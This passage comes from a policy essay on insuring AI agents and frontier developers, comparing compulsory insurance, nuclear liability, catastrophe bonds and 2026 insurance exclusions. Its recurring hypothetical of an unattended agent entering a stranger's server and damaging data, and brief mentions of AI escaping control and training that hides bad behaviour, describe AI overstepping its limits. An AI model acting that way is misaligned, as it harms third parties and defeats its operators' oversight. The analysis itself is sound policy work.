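A legislature could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. This doesn't weaken their incentive to take care, but it excludes firms that could pay for the harm they are expected to cause but not for the worst accident. Shavell concludes that compulsory full insurance is desirable for firms that can borrow against their profits, provided that insurers can observe how much care the firms take. If insurers can't, a minimum-asset rule may be better.

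He also limits the case for both requirements to harm suffered by third parties. Customers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer. The case for mandatory insurance is therefore stronger for an agent that breaks into a stranger's server than for a chatbot that misleads its own user. However, many chatbot users probably know too little about the risks to bargain over them.

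### Insurers in place of auditors

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes that insurers check frontier developers. He was responding to plans like Ball's for private certifiers, which several bills call independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations of this kind. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations.

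Under these plans, the developer usually chooses and pays the organisation that certifies it. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities could shop around for a favourable rating. A government could withdraw the licences of lenient certifiers, but it would need technical expertise to identify them, and the plans use private certifiers because governments lack that expertise.

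Supporters of certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of consumer products and charges manufacturers for the tests. Weil replies that fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned down. He thinks manufacturers' fees do little harm today because the people who buy an appliance are usually the people it might injure, so they demand honest tests. AI, however, can injure people who never chose to use it.

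Under Weil's scheme, the government would set a minimum amount of cover, which could vary with the circumstances, and check that insurers were solvent. Insurers, or outside specialists they hired, would assess each developer based on the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and how it deploys its models. Insurers would charge more when they had little evidence, so a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to evaluate. The developer would still be liable for harm and would bear part of each loss itself.

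A policy would last a year and cover all of the developer's operations, so ordinary model updates would not need new cover. The insurer would reassess the risk after a significant change, such as:

- a new frontier training run
- a decision to publish a model's weights
- capabilities beyond those it had evaluated

An insurer and a paid auditor both want to keep the developer as a client. But an insurer that is too lenient must eventually pay the claims, which gives it a reason for rigour that the auditor lacks. (Whether insurers price safety accurately in practice is another matter.)

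The incentive disappears for losses that would bankrupt the insurer too. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and accepts that no private pool of capital could cover an AI disaster of that size. For such risks, an insurer has no more at stake than an auditor. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and leave the extreme risks to public oversight and other tools, including punitive damages for near misses.

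He also expects precautions against insurable losses to reduce the larger dangers. Better containment, for instance, would help against both another breach like the one at Hugging Face and a much worse escape. The argument is weaker for training that only hides a model's bad behaviour, since that training could also lower the premium.

Weil says the government would not need to judge which models are safe, but checking an insurer's solvency could require some knowledge of their safety. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) points out that one model's failure may affect many applications. An insurer with a thousand apparently separate policies could then receive a thousand claims in one week. A regulator cannot decide how much capital the insurer needs without some idea of how likely that is.

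### Who must insure, and for how much

Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for "certain AI applications". They distinguish agents from other AI tools by how much the agents act directly in the world, towards long-term goals and with little human intervention, but concede that a fully satisfactory definition of AI agency is hard to find. A law that required insurance only for agents would need such a definition.

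Weil's 2026 proposal avoids this by requiring insurance for developers rather than agents. Legislators would still have to decide which developers to cover, and a computing threshold would exempt the start-up in the earlier example, which trained a small model with 10^24 operations. The freight broker would also be exempt because it is a deployer.

Mistakes in this definition matter less than mistakes in a ban. If the law accidentally covers the maker of a spam filter, the maker pays a small premium, whereas a badly drafted ban could make the maker a criminal. This is a reason to define the group broadly. However, some people who publish free models may find no insurer willing to cover them at any price, and if insurance is compulsory, the insurers' refusal would amount to a ban.

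Setting the minimum amount of cover causes a similar difficulty. If the law requires $1 billion, a developer worth $10 billion still cannot pay for a $100 billion loss. If it requires $100 billion and no insurer sells that much, no developer can operate legally, however safe its models are. Legislators who want developers to carry more cover when their agents work unattended must also define unattended work.

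The events that lead to reassessment are easier to define, because insurers and developers can do so by contract. They can use different wording for each developer and change it every year, which a legislature could hardly do. But victims have no say in that wording. After an accident, the insurer might refuse to pay because the developer had not reported a new capability, and the developer might dispute that the capability was new. In many countries, motor-insurance law stops insurers from using some such arguments against injured people, and an AI statute could do the same.

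### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, combines compulsory insurance with a limit on liability. Owners of commercial reactors must take responsibility for the public's claims after a nuclear accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describe where the money comes from:

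- Private insurance pays up to $500 million for each site.
- If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors contribute equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion altogether.
- A 5% surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.
- Congress decides whether to provide anything more.

The owners pay their contributions only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full $15 billion would take over six years. No accident has yet required these contributions. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million, including living expenses for families who had left their homes.

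Nobody may run a reactor without a licence, so it is easy to identify who must insure. The amount is less straightforward. The statute, as reproduced on OpenJurist, refers to the maximum liability insurance "available from private sources", so the first layer of insurance depends on how much insurers will sell rather than how much damage a reactor could do. The regulations on eCFR set lower sums for smaller reactors, such as $2.5 million for some with a thermal power between one and ten megawatts.

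Reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts do not contribute to the second layer. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant designed by NuScale, with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. The plant would generate up to 462 megawatts, but a single policy of at most $74 million would cover it. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would have to contribute to the second layer as if it were one large reactor. The threshold treats similar plants very differently, even though megawatts are much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model.

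Price-Anderson also depends on the definition of an event. Reactor owners must give up most of their legal defences only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a severe release of radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 1980 that the Three Mile Island accident did not qualify.

### Critical AI Occurrences

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts this system to AI. Frontier developers would have to insure against "Critical AI Occurrences", which Trout defines as events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability for these events would be strict, exclusive (victims could sue only the developer) and capped, perhaps at around $200 billion.

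Making the developer exclusively liable reduces litigation and stops one accident from producing claims against several policyholders of the same insurer, which leaves the insurer more capital to cover the developer. But a company that connects a model to a power station and leaves it running then owes victims nothing if this causes a Critical AI Occurrence. Trout justifies this by citing research that deployers become less able to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. That seems doubtful for a deployer that chose to give an agent control of a power station.

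He suggests that the definition could refer to the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the people and objects affected. Courts could apply a monetary threshold without a theory of agency, but it would not cover events that could have been catastrophic but were not. If legislators used "the system escaped human control" as the technical failure, courts would have to decide how much control counts, as they would under ControlAI's draft ban.

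The definition would also give people reasons to argue against their usual interests. Suppose the agent at the power station causes a two-hour blackout that costs local factories $50 million, after the deployer carelessly ignored several alarms. The deployer would insist that the blackout could easily have become a catastrophe, because the label "Critical AI Occurrence" would free it from liability. If the damage were $300 billion, a negligent developer would want the label too, because it would cap the developer's liability. In both cases, a court or agency would have to decide what counts as a Critical AI Occurrence before anyone knew whom the victims could sue or for how much.

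### Sharing the loss among rivals

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making the other frontier developers pay for losses beyond one company's means. Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from its computing power, model size and AI revenue, whereas the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost equally among nuclear reactors.

Suppose five developers are worth $10 billion each, and one causes a $30 billion loss. It pays everything it has, and the other four split the remaining $20 billion in proportion to their riskiness, so a firm that accounts for 40% of their combined riskiness owes $8 billion. If the loss were $100 billion, the other four would owe $90 billion but have only $40 billion, so one accident could bankrupt the whole industry unless the law capped their contributions.

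The firm that caused the accident still loses only its own $10 billion. Friedman expects the additional deterrence to come from its rivals, who would have a reason to inspect it, share safety tools and agree on common standards. He suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law. Trout describes something similar in the nuclear industry, where utilities that belong to an insurer they jointly own must join an institute that inspects their plants. When managers at one utility ignored warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the utility dismissed two of its top executives. But AI developers compete much more directly than most nuclear utilities, and may be reluctant to show each other unreleased models.

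The measures of riskiness in Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* are mostly measures of size. A developer that supervises all its agents would owe as much as an equally large one that supervises none, unless the formula also took supervision into account. Friedman acknowledges that the law would have to define which firms belong to the scheme and which events require them to pay. The simplest event he proposes is the insolvency of the responsible firm, which a court can establish without considering what the AI did. But he worries that relying on insolvency could destroy a company close to a breakthrough in safety, so he also considers using a fixed sum or a public authority's decision as the trigger.

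Friedman accepts that the scheme adds nothing if courts rarely hold developers liable. The start-up with the small model might also fall outside the scheme, and its victims could then recover only what the start-up owned.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors before a disaster. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI. Investors pay into a separate legal entity, which keeps their money in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly return, called a coupon, for taking the risk. If a specified AI catastrophe occurs, the entity releases the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it. The entity already holds the full amount it has promised, so unlike an insurer, it cannot run out of money to pay.

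The authors assume an expected loss of 2% a year and add four to six times that amount to persuade investors to accept such an uncertain risk, which makes the coupon 10% to 14% of the money invested. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, their $50 million would support between $350 million and $500 million of cover. That is about as much as the private insurance on one nuclear site, for which the owner of a single reactor pays roughly $1.1 million a year. The authors think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but even that is no more than 5% of a $100 billion loss.

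Developers would pay a lower coupon if they scored well on an independent index of their safety practices. As with insurance, this rewards care only if the index measures care accurately.

The bond contract must also specify the catastrophe. The authors consider three possibilities:

- a court award, which is accurate but can take years
- a measurable event, such as an AI "autonomously gaining access to resources above a certain threshold"
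- total losses from AI across the industry

The measurable event allows quick payment but requires a definition of "autonomously" precise enough for investors to risk their money on. If the agent had a stolen password and an inattentive employee had clicked "yes", the investors would deny that it had acted autonomously. Basing payment on industry-wide losses avoids that dispute, but someone must still decide which losses AI caused, and a careful developer's investors could lose money because of a careless competitor. The paper suggests combining the methods, so that a measurable event would cause the money to be set aside until a court confirmed liability.

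### Do caps and backstops weaken deterrence?

Critics of Price-Anderson regard its limit on liability as a subsidy, because reactor owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares the limit with the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation. Media reports put the damage to the public at more than $90 billion, while a similar accident in the United States would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Supporters of the act reply that it guarantees a source of money for victims, who might get nothing from an ordinary lawsuit or have to wait much longer.

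Trout replies to the critics that bankruptcy limits liability even without a cap. A developer worth $10 billion with uncapped liability considers at most $10 billion of the harm. If the law caps its liability at $200 billion and makes it insure for that amount, its premium reflects up to $200 billion of the harm. A cap can therefore strengthen deterrence if it is well above what the developer could pay and the developer must insure up to it.

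The Price-Anderson Act does not meet these conditions for a wealthy owner. Suppose a utility has $20 billion in assets and one reactor, and an accident there causes $16 billion of damage. Its insurer pays the first $500 million, and the utility then contributes about $163 million, the same as the owner of every other reactor. Without the act, it could lose most of its assets. The risk of losing a valuable plant and its licence still gives the utility reason to be careful, but a developer whose model does damage elsewhere may still own a working model afterwards.

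Trout's version has the opposite difficulty. Nobody sells $200 billion of liability cover for AI, and Weil estimates that insurers now cover at most about $10 billion. Trout expects the government to reinsure or indemnify losses that private insurers cannot cover. If the government does this for free, the developer's premium reflects only the privately insured losses, and the incentive to prevent larger ones disappears. Trout's separate plan for a government fee on large training runs would restore some of that incentive, but only if the fee matched the risk.

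Weil also suggests a public backstop, modelled on the American programme in which the government shares the cost of terrorist attacks with insurers. That programme limits payments to $100 billion a year, and Weil notes that Congress could set a different limit for AI.

Trout doubts that a limit much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. He thinks it would mainly reduce how much frontier AI they develop, which he considers a drawback because of the technology's possible benefits. But one of the main reasons to prefer strict liability to negligence is that it would also reduce the amount of risky activity, so people who want fewer unattended agents might prefer the higher limit.

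## What insurers have done with cyber, vehicle and AI risks

Compulsory insurance would discourage unattended agents only if insurers charged more for them than for supervised ones. Weil expects insurers to measure such differences in risk because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. Insurers have had the same incentive to measure computer security for more than twenty years but have mostly not managed to.

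### Two decades of cyber insurance

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when their data had leaked. Class actions followed, and insurers began selling cover for the legal costs, which grew into cyber insurance. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the market. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, officials and companies hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, offer discounts to customers who took them, and update their demands at each yearly renewal. They expected insurers to adapt faster than a regulator, which might need years to write one rule. Supporters of AI insurance now make much the same argument.

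The cyber insurance market grew, but the expected discounts for good security mostly never came. Insurers rely on long questionnaires about their customers' precautions. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of a password, even if it forgot to switch it on for some old accounts. Questionnaires miss lapses like this one and the warehouse company's forgotten password. Since insurers couldn't measure security, most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a customer that improved its security paid about the same as before.

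Insurers also had little data. Companies seldom had to report attacks other than leaks of personal information, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers' claims files often didn't show which safeguards had been in place, because the lawyers they sent to manage an incident sometimes kept that information out of the record in case a plaintiff obtained it. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until it pays, rose far beyond what insurers had expected. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

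Insurers most feared a cyber failure that could hit customers in every country and industry at once, such as a flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud service. Many therefore excluded attacks by states and attacks on critical infrastructure, and limited how much cover they sold.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect all of this to happen again with AI. Companies can hide most AI incidents, few insurers employ people who can assess a model, nobody agrees on which safeguards work, and thousands of businesses depend on the same few models. They make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are public and may be frequent enough to forecast reliably. Losses from an agent that transfers money to the wrong account are harder to forecast, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI.

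Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have legislators require incident reports, audits and tests in advance. They admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in choosing safeguards. Their argument is therefore strongest for reporting, which a government can require without knowing which precautions work.

### Trout's conditions

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that insurers can reduce harm under the right conditions. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, but he finished the research before joining. His reply is based on a longer article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, published in December 2025.

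Trout starts from the premise that insurance makes policyholders less careful, so it can reduce harm overall only where something else has already made them too careless. He thinks frontier AI developers meet this condition for several reasons. They could not pay for a catastrophe, they are racing for market share, and their rivals benefit from whatever they spend on safety research. Young companies with confident founders also tend to neglect unlikely disasters. Trout sees much less for insurers to correct in small accidents and in products that injure their own buyers, where the market already gives sellers some reason to take care.

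What insurers pay must also depend on how much harm occurs. If hiring lawyers reduces claims for less money than hiring engineers, insurers will hire lawyers. In the 1910s, American states made employers liable for workplace injuries without proof of fault, and insurers responded by sending inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Some of the credit belongs to better machinery, but the example still supports strict liability, which gives companies less reason to hide evidence of carelessness.

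Another condition is that insurers can keep up with the risk. Trout says cyber insurers have started to do so by scanning customers' networks continuously and agreeing on a few controls to require, such as multi-factor authentication. He thinks AI may be easier to test than nuclear power was, since an insurer can pay people to attack a live model but can't do the equivalent to a reactor. But the insurer needs access to the model. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which says insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk" when developers restrict their most capable models.

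Trout adds that crude prices still help. Cyber insurance is profitable, so premiums based on size and industry must roughly cover the claims, and a company that does more of a risky activity pays more. That is a fair point about AI use in general, but it does not extend to autonomy. Suppose the firm in the earlier example of supervised and unattended agents is fully insured, and its premium is half of what the agent earns. It keeps 5 of the 10 that the unattended agent earns and 3.5 of the supervised agent's 7, so it leaves the agent unattended. The insurer collects 5, which covers the expected harm of 5, and has no financial reason to notice anything wrong. Any other percentage would leave the unattended agent more profitable too. (Profitable premiums don't show that customers became more secure, either.)

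Trout thinks insurers do their best work on rare and enormous losses, provided they know they are covering them. In the 1970s nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. The insurers were much closer. Their own payments were limited, however, so the example is better evidence of their ability to judge how often accidents happen than how much the worst one would cost. Insurers restricted terrorism cover or left the market only after paying $32.5 billion for the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some building projects then stopped because banks would not lend without cover.

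Trout's last condition concerns who the insurer is. An insurer competing for customers may relax its checks or charge too little. One that covers a whole industry keeps more of the benefit when safety improves, as a fire insurer in eighteenth-century Philadelphia gained when one brick house protected the wooden ones beside it. A pure captive, at the other extreme, is a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, so it has no independence from the firm it is supposed to check. Google and Microsoft already use captives, and Trout expects the major AI developers to do the same.

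Trout concludes that insurers could considerably reduce harm from frontier AI but won't do so by default. He recommends a narrow legal mandate for catastrophic risks that forbids pure captives and encourages a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. He disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff less than the titles suggest, because neither side trusts an ordinary competitive market to make AI safer. His proposal leaves out the freight broker, whose $400,000 accident is far too small for the mutual, so the broker would buy its cover in the kind of market that Schwarcz and Wolff describe.

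### Britain's self-driving cars

Motor insurance has the data that AI insurance lacks, and drivers in Britain have had to buy it since the 1930s. Parliament still found that it needed a definition of autonomy. When a person drives, someone hurt in a crash normally has to prove that a driver was careless. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 removes that burden if an insured automated vehicle causes the accident while "driving itself". The insurer then pays, and can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. (CSIS credits the later Automated Vehicles Act 2024 with strict liability for manufacturers, but the victim's direct claim is against the insurer, under the 2018 act.)

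Under the 2018 act, a vehicle is driving itself when it is in a mode in which no person is controlling it or needs to monitor it. Suppose a car on a motorway signals its driver to take over and hits a van three seconds later. If the car was still driving itself, the insurer owes the van driver compensation without proof of fault, and may also owe compensation to the person in the driving seat. If the driver had already taken the wheel, the van driver must prove carelessness, so the two sides have a reason to dispute whether the driver took over in those three seconds.

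The definition handles inattentive monitors better than ControlAI's draft ban does, because it depends on whether the mode *needs* a human monitor, not on whether the person in the seat was really paying attention. For the broker's night clerk, who approved 40 actions without reading them, the equivalent question would be whether the agent was in a mode that needed approval. Somebody must still decide which modes need a human. The 2018 act gave that job for cars to the transport secretary, who keeps a list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves. The 2024 act creates a formal authorisation for vehicles that can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The insurance rules of the 2018 act took effect in April 2021. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the 2024 act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

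Britain needed this definition because it made liability strict for automated driving and kept fault for human driving, not because it made insurance compulsory. In Germany, the keeper of a car is liable up to a statutory limit without proof of fault, so the injured person's claim against the keeper does not depend on whether the car was driving itself. A legislature could similarly make the broker liable without proof of fault for all damage its software causes, including damage from a bug in an ordinary script. It would have to define agents only if it wanted to limit strict liability to them.

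### The exclusions of 2026

An insurance policy written before AI was a concern may pay for an accident involving AI because the policy doesn't exclude it. The industry calls this silent cover. CSIS cites a July 2026 report by AIUC and others that put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in unpriced silent cover.

Many American insurers have prepared to end it. They often use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. Since January 2026 ISO has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes:

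- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) from a general liability policy
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and finished work

All three exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a machine-based learning system or model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". The broker's agent meets this definition because a language model writes its commands, and so does a chatbot that only drafts letters. A script that a programmer wrote by hand does not, because nobody trained it on data. A spam filter arguably does, since labelling a message as spam might count as a response. The exclusions apply regardless of autonomy, whether an agent runs unattended all weekend or a clerk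 approves its every step.

Other insurers have written broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's, for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". It applies to use by any person or entity, so a company could lose cover because someone unconnected to it used AI. CSIS points out that the word "alleged" may let an insurer refuse a claim because a plaintiff mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the loss. Hamilton Select's exclusion, quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, also applies to alleged use, but only "by the insured".

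Nobody seems to know how many companies have lost cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions in 49 states by mid-2026. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the same number of exclusions as "in force", but insurers can file an exclusion without using it. AIG filed one and said it had no current plans to apply it. A Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). CSIS reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* puts approvals at over 41% and rejections below 1%,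 so many requests may still have been pending at the time of the count.

CSIS calls this regulation by withdrawal, and argues that for many businesses an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. The non-profit Fathom sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends the licensed verification bodies that Fathom designed. Cyber insurers have retreated less. Reuters reported in August that they were mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI (*As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*). In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because policies that don't mention AI already cover some of its risks and new AI policies will grow as cyber insurance did.

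An exclusion for AI makes the policyholder, rather than the insurer, pay for harm its agent causes, though it does not put a price on the agent's autonomy. A strictly liable broker with enough money to pay for that harm therefore has as much reason to supervise its agent as an uninsured firm, which is a better result than a premium based on revenue would produce. A broker without enough money would leave its agent unsupervised and be unable to compensate the warehouse company. A third broker might stop using AI altogether, even with supervision, because its customers insist on proof of insurance.

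### Policies for agents

Ordinary cyber policies are poorly suited to agents. Most are written for security events, such as a stranger breaking in, but an agent can do damage with access that its owner deliberately gave it. According to Reuters, some insurers might treat a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed as a non-cyber event. CSIS notes that a policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does. In the warehouse case, the company's insurer would probably treat the incident as an unauthorised login by an outsider. The broker's insurer might find no intrusion, only that the broker's own software had performed badly.

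A few new policies address agents directly. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes one that the insurer Cowbell will sell to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. It pays after an "AI Incident", which includes an AI system exceeding its authority, acting without required approval, exposing data or producing inaccurate or unsafe output. These tests depend heavily on what the customer told its agent. If the broker had limited the agent to a list of servers, the login clearly exceeded the agent's authority. But if the broker had told the agent to find the records by whatever means it could, the insurer might say the agent stayed within its authority.

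This cleverly avoids a general definition of autonomy and gives firms a reason to write down what their agents may do. It works less well for firms that set no limits on their agents, which are the firms a legislator would worry about most.

| Wording | Unattended agent enters a stranger's server and damages property | Employee sends a libellous letter that a chatbot drafted | Hand-written script with a bug deletes files |
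|---|---|---|---|
| ISO exclusion CG 40 47 | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Berkley exclusion | Excluded | Excluded | Probably not excluded |
| Cowbell policy | Covered if the agent exceeded its authority | Possibly covered as inaccurate output | Not covered |

Other policies define AI in ways that could leave the buyer without cover. Bloomberg Law quotes one form that covers systems with "human-defined objectives". An insurer could argue that nobody at the broker defined the objective of tidying a stranger's database. A second form covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", which suits an agent better. Some policies cover a model only if it is "declared and scheduled" and does its declared job. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Read strictly, that could exclude almost any agent built on a large language model.

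Two insurers do try to measure what they cover. Munich Re agrees an error rate with the customer for one use of AI and pays if the system exceeds it. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can handle narrow guarantees like this, but think such guarantees don't cover the larger safety risks. AIUC insures agents for up to $50 million if they meet its own safety standard, and outside evaluators check every quarter that they do. Of the insurers on the market, AIUC is the closest to the kind Weil has in mind. Testudo, a competitor, promises customers no "invasive, time-consuming audits", which is the competitive pressure that Schwarcz and Wolff predicted. Testudo also refuses to insure developers that sell their models as a service and companies that customise someone else's model.

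The largest developers can buy little cover compared with the claims against them. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, and says Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Insurers with so little capital at stake have little reason to study what a developer's agents might do.

### Changing and contesting the wording

Insurers can revise a definition much faster than a legislature. ISO's exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026, and by July Verisk had confirmed it was working on new ones for agents. Parliament passed its second act on self-driving vehicles six years after its first. But a mistake in a standard form also spreads quickly. More than 60 American insurance groups have filed AI exclusions, mostly using the ISO templates, so one badly chosen phrase could affect thousands of businesses in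 the same year.

State regulators can reject a policy form but hardly ever do. Customers can bargain at renewal or switch insurers. Large customers have insurance brokers to argue for them, but a small freight broker will more often take the policy it is offered. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers exclude AI broadly.

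After a loss, customers can sue, and judges read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it. National Law Review suggests that a definition of AI broad enough to include predictive text invites such a challenge. Insurance Journal reported in July 2026 that no leading case had yet settled how courts will read the AI exclusions, and similar questions in cyber insurance have been slow to resolve. The drug company Merck lost about $1.4 billion in the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, and its insurers refused to pay, citing their policies' exclusion of acts of war. Merck won on appeal in 2023. The parties settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's supreme court was due to hear the case, so that court never ruled on the wording.

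The warehouse company can do none of this, and an exclusion in the broker's policy might leave it suing a firm that cannot pay. If the law made insurance compulsory, legislators would have to limit what insurers may exclude. They could require cover for all damage caused by software, which would be simple but expensive. They could instead require cover for damage caused by AI agents acting without approval, but the statute would then have to define those terms.
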